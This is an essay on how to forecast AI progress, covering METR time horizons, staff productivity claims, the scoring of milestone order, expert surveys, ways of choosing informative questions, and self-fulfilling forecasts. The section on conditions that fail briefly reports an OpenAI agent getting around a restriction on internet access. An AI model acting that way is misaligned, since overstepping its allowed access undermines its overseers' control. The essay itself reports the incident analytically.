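If Anthropic's staff are right about their own productivity, the speed milestones arrived early. They reported working four times as fast in April and about twelve times as fast in October, the latter being double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. But self-reports like these were already disputed by early 2026. In *wunan's shortform*, the forum user wunan quoted the view that a claimed doubling of output, taken at face value, put AI ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios. The thread also contains the objection that programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.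 In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to base his estimate on the amount of code produced rather than on opinion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, on standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. His result is compatible with the June milestone of almost three times but doesn't establish it.

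Another check uses Redwood Research's own estimate that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's November report puts the speedup from AI at the same level, 1.7 times. That would mean engineers were working about ten times as fast, well past September's fivefold milestone. This overstates the engineering speedup if AI also helped with other work, such as choosing experiments, and METR's range allows a much smaller overall speedup.

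The task-length milestones are harder to check. Redwood Research guessed that a model's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks is about half its horizon on METR's tasks. If so, a horizon of two working weeks (80 hours) on company tasks would correspond to 160 hours on METR's tasks. METR considers its May results unreliable at a tenth of that length.

The 6% was based largely on METR's trend, which in late 2025 implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. METR reported both horizons in May. Redwood Research had other reasons for doubt that nobody has tested yet. Full automation means beating the best engineers at their hardest tasks, while METR compares AI with good engineers. AI might take a long time to gain the last few skills, and another one to four years might pass between automating engineering and building powerful AI.

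Redwood Research also said in advance that it would raise its probability from 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making engineers three times as fast and usually completing tasks that take several weeks. This is more useful than a promise to "update on the evidence", because readers can check whether the forecaster kept to it. But Redwood Research set these milestones and Anthropic never accepted them, so Anthropic can say that a missed one was never part of its forecast. Forecasters can rule out that defence only by publishing their own milestones.

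### Why order deserves its own forecast

If a chip shortage delays every milestone by two years, every date in the forecast will be wrong, but the order can still be right. The order can also matter more than the dates. For example, an official responsible for hospital computers needs to know whether AI will be able to find flaws in old software before it can repair them safely, whichever year that happens.

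A forecaster can predict order with pairwise questions, giving a probability that A comes before B. As an invented example, take three milestones: AI proves a famous conjecture and mathematicians accept the proof (A), a large software company runs without human programmers (B), and a robot can clean an unfamiliar home (C). Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, give these dates:

| Milestone | Ana | Ben | What happens |
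|---|---|---|---|
| A: conjecture | 2027 | 2030 | 2029 |
| B: software company | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| C: robot | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |

Ben's dates are each off by one year and Ana's by two, so Ben wins on dates. They also give probabilities for the order:

| Pair | Ana | Ben | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| B before C | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| A before C | 90% | 60% | Yes |

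Ana's average Brier score is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²)/3, or about 0.05. Ben's is (0.7² + 0.3² + 0.4²)/3, or about 0.25, which he could have matched by answering 50% to everything.

Ana's forecast is also easier to correct. When A arrives in 2029, a reader can see that she was two years early and add two years to her other dates, which makes them exactly right. Ben was a year late on A, but subtracting a year from his other dates makes both of them less accurate.

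Pairwise questions also have a practical advantage, because each is settled as soon as either milestone arrives. The proof in 2029 settles two of the three questions, three years before the robot arrives. The forecaster needs to say beforehand how a question will be resolved if neither milestone arrives by a final date, or if both arrive too close together to tell which was first.

Readers can catch some mistakes without waiting at all. Write p(AB) for the probability that A comes before B. Whatever happens, A can't come before B, B before C and C before A, and the reverse circle is impossible as well. This means that

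0 ≤ p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1

Ana's numbers give 0.6 and Ben's give 0.4. Someone who answered 90%, 90% and 60% would get 1.2, so at least one of those answers has to change.

A good score for order doesn't show that a forecaster knows when anything will happen. Someone who dated all three milestones a century too late would still get the order right, and a random guess has a one-in-six chance of doing the same. Adding milestones makes a lucky success less likely, but the evidence grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Ten milestones make 45 pairs, and a single milestone that arrives far out of order can make nine of them wrong. Forecasters should also publish dates, and have dates and order scored separately.

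The time between milestones also needs its own question, because subtracting one median date from another usually overestimates the wait. Suppose milestone A takes 1, 2 or 9 years, each equally likely, and milestone B then takes a further 1, 2 or 9. The median date for A is two years away. The nine possible totals for B are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18, so its median date is ten years away. The gap between the medians is eight years, but the median wait from A to B is two.

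Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), from spring 2026, gives median dates about three and a half years apart for two of its milestones. The first is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, and the second is AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. But the expected wait for the second once the first arrives is only about 1.75 years, so a planner who subtracted the medians would think she had twice as long to prepare.

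### Rules for predicting what comes first

Moravec's paradox is an early rule about the order in which AI gains abilities. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. The rule implies that AI will prove theorems before it can clean a stranger's kitchen. But it is imprecise, since machines learned perceptual skills such as recognising faces and speech well before they could do hard mathematics.

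Task length gives a more precise rule. If AI's time horizon keeps growing, AI should be able to do tasks that take people an hour before it can do tasks that take a month. This holds fairly well among METR's tasks, but not across different kinds of tasks. Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that the best public models could complete half of one class of software tasks that take people between a month and several years. METR's figure for such models on its own tasks was about 12 hours. The gap arose because the longer tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. The author had expected horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, and now thinks the factor is around 20 and could be over 100.

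AI benefits in two ways when work is easy to check. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can mark them, and the trained model can write its own tests and keep fixing what fails. But easy checking isn't enough when a task depends on ideas. In the author's experiments, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on very large software projects. On a hard AI research problem that was also easy to check, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

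Redwood Research ranks tasks by who can check them. AI does best where it can check its own work, worse where only its trainers can check it, and worst where checking is hard for everyone. The largest drop seems to come between the first two, which suggests that being able to correct mistakes while working matters more than training.

A commenter under the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposes a different rule. Many of these huge projects are easy to split into pieces, so a large team of people who knew little about the whole could also have done them. On this view, AI should do worse on tasks that such a team couldn't do, even if those tasks are easy to check.

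The rules usually agree, so a forecaster who wants to know which is best has to look for pairs where they don't:

| Pair | Moravec's paradox | Task length | Ease of checking | Ease of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep new theorem with a computer-checked proof, or a robot that tidies any kitchen | Theorem | Kitchen | Theorem | No clear prediction |
| Working copy of a huge commercial program, or one afternoon's advice on which research to fund | No clear prediction | Advice | Program | Program |
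| Reliable thousand-page reference book, or a short proof that needs one clever idea | No clear prediction | Depends on the proof | Proof | Book |

The last pair is the most useful because it distinguishes between the two rules that explain the software results equally well. So far, no rule has a long enough record of advance predictions to deserve much confidence.

### The order that researchers expected

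AI Impacts surveyed researchers about when they expected AI to reach many specific achievements, so their answers also give a predicted order. Part of that order has been correct. In 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026 and truck driving by 2027, and language models became good at the first two before driverless trucks were common.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 got the order of progress in mathematics and physical work wrong. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by the early 2020s, and to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition around 2050. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while robots were still folding clothes slowly in demonstrations. A forecast based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find physical skills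 harder than abstract reasoning, would have been more accurate, and the paradox was already almost thirty years old at the time of the survey.

In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI at least even odds of being able to do each of these tasks by 2028: build a payment website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much later, in 2047. The large software projects of 2026 suggest that AI could build the website, at least, well before 2028.

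The December 2024 survey produced the strangest order. Its median date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, twelve years after its date for HLMI. Both dates could be right, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years for a problem that has defeated them all. But HLMI would be cheap enough to run in huge numbers, so twelve years is a long time for it to need. Probably few respondents compared the two dates.

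Three results from 2026 bear on the prediction, and they differ in size and in how thoroughly anyone has checked them:

- In mid-May OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to The Washington Post (2026). It concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart.
- In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Todd notes that the result is still unverified.
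- In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors, so those are unverified too.

Whether AI has reached the survey's milestone depends on how strictly one reads it. On a loose reading, AI may have reached it in May, since an eighty-year-old conjecture is long-standing. A strict reading requires a Millennium Prize problem and a proof that mathematicians accept, and nobody knows yet whether AI has met that standard. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, it would also settle whether the milestone or HLMI came first, since few people think HLMI already exists. Respondents would then have been wrong about the order as well as the speed of progress, and moving all their dates earlier wouldn't correct the order.

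Forecasters who knew far more were also surprised. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

Careful wording doesn't always prevent disputes about what happened. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems that summer, she decided the prediction had failed, but on checking found the answer less clear than she had assumed. A proof good enough for a top journal may matter more than a published paper, but only the paper gives an unambiguous date.

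### Questions that divide the rival views

A question can test rival views against each other only if they would answer it differently, so it helps to know first where they agree. In November 2025, contributors to *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* describing their common ground. They expect most existing benchmarks to saturate soon, but think AI may keep failing at mundane tasks. They also think that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

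This rules out many popular forecasting questions. Neither another saturated benchmark nor a chatbot that fails to book a holiday would support either side. The two sides disagree about whether AI that does well on such tests will soon be able to run AI research, and how quickly the rest of the economy will then change.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method for finding better questions, which it calls conditional trees. In a 2024 study, researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what events in the coming years would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each event became a branching point in a tree, with estimates of how likely it was and how likely extinction would be with and without it. The interviews produced 75 questions. Other superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answer to each question.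 They expected to learn roughly nine times as much from the questions due by 2030 as from popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

The calculation behind this is short. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability q. She would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. One simple measure of the question's value is the average squared change in her forecast:

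value = q × (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀)²

A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that scores on a certain benchmark will pass a target next year. If they do, she would move to 41%, and if they don't, to 31%. The value of this prediction is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.0009. She also gives a 30% chance that a leading AI company will halve its research staff without slowing down. If that happens, she would move to 68%, and if it doesn't, to 28%. The value of this prediction is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4², or about 0.034, which is 37 times as high.

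The formula measures how much one person expects to learn from an event. The event can settle an argument between two people only if they give it different probabilities and its outcome will be known soon. Both uses depend on people reporting honestly how they would change their minds. Forecasters can easily promise a large change and later find a reason not to make it, so they should publish these conditional probabilities along with the question.

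One good question about the speed of AI progress is when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked it, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Getting from METR's May figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, so at one doubling every four months the trend would reach it around October 2026. Someone who trusts the trend therefore expects this soon, more than three years before someone who trusts the experts does. However, both sides in the *Asterisk* statement could accept either answer, so it won't settle what happens afterwards.

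A forecaster can predict the gap between capability and use. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a diffusion gap that starts when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He compares this with personal computers, which he estimates took about twenty years to reach most jobs after becoming useful for them.

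Nobody can measure the whole gap yet, because it hasn't started, but the two sides could measure it for single occupations. They could agree on a test of whether AI can do most of what a translator or a junior programmer does, then record how long employers take to hand over half of the work once AI passes. They would need to choose the occupations in advance, so that neither side could pick the ones that suited its view, and include some in which a mistake could injure someone.

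### When the test disappears

A well-written prediction can still become impossible to score if the benchmark it depends on saturates or a developer drops the measure. Redwood Research warned that METR's tasks might no longer be informative by the end of 2026. Its fallback was other benchmarks and "qualitative reporting", which leaves too much freedom to someone who wants a particular answer.

A forecaster can prepare for a measure becoming unreliable by naming a replacement and a judge when she writes the question. She might say that METR's measure will settle the question as long as METR considers it reliable, and that five named engineers will decide by majority vote if METR doesn't. She can also set her threshold well below the highest level the test can measure. If a new version of the test replaces an old one, somebody should run the same models on both to see how far the scores shift.

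The evidence may also exist without being public. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Outsiders may therefore be unable to answer a question about how fast Anthropic's software is improving, but they can answer one about what METR will conclude. If a question doesn't name its judge, Anthropic and METR could soon give it different official answers. METR has already questioned whether Anthropic's July models were below the company's own warning threshold, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat.

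### When a condition fails

Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their forecast for 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause tool-use training for its most capable models. Neither the forecasters nor their critics have said whether pauses like these are substantial.

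A forecaster could set a numerical threshold in advance for how long a pause in training would make a prediction's condition fail. For example, the condition could count as failed if any of the three leading developers stops training its most capable models for more than 60 days in total. For shorter pauses, the forecaster could extend the deadline by one day for each day lost.

A harder problem is that companies are most likely to slow down when AI is advancing fastest. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. At full speed, AGI would arrive by the deadline in 80% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, or 45% overall. Companies slow down in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, and whenever they do, AGI misses the deadline. Three different forecasts are then correct:

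- AGI has a 45% chance if companies are made to go at full speed whatever happens.
- It has a 32% chance in the cases where they turn out not to slow down, because most of those are slow cases.
- It has a 21% chance overall.

A forecaster who correctly says 45% will look overconfident if people score her only when no slowdown occurs. She should say which of the three figures she means and always include the overall one, which can be scored whatever the companies do.

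Astral Codex Ten describes the same difficulty in politics. Voters may throw out a government because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after the opposition wins doesn't show that the opposition caused it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study how well AI systems distinguish causation from correlation. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how often the result changes, but nobody can replay 2026 without the pauses to run the same test.

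### When the forecast changes the outcome

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The industry came to use the prediction as a schedule, and from the 1990s chip companies published joint roadmaps of what their suppliers would have to deliver and when. Progress matched the prediction partly because companies were working to meet it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated in 2020 that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher had fallen steeply even though the doubling had continued.

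AI companies' dates are often plans as well as predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as one of the company's "internal goals". The company can put more money and staff into meeting that date, or use a generous definition of an automated AI researcher when the date comes. A forecaster can also predict inputs, such as spending and staff, to help distinguish foresight from the effect of extra effort. If the milestone arrives on time but takes three times the expected spending, she underestimated how hard the task was, even though she got the date right.

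A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and call for an urgent pause in the same post. If governments followed that advice and no such AI appeared in 2027, a scorer would count the forecast as a miss, even though it might have been right about what would have happened without the pause.

Forecasters with no public influence can write down their predictions, lodge them with a third party and open them on the due date. A sealed prediction can't attract investors or frighten a government, so it gives a cleaner test of skill, but it can't serve as a warning. People who believe the danger is close will want to publish, but they can first deposit a private forecast that includes how likely they think others are to heed the warning.
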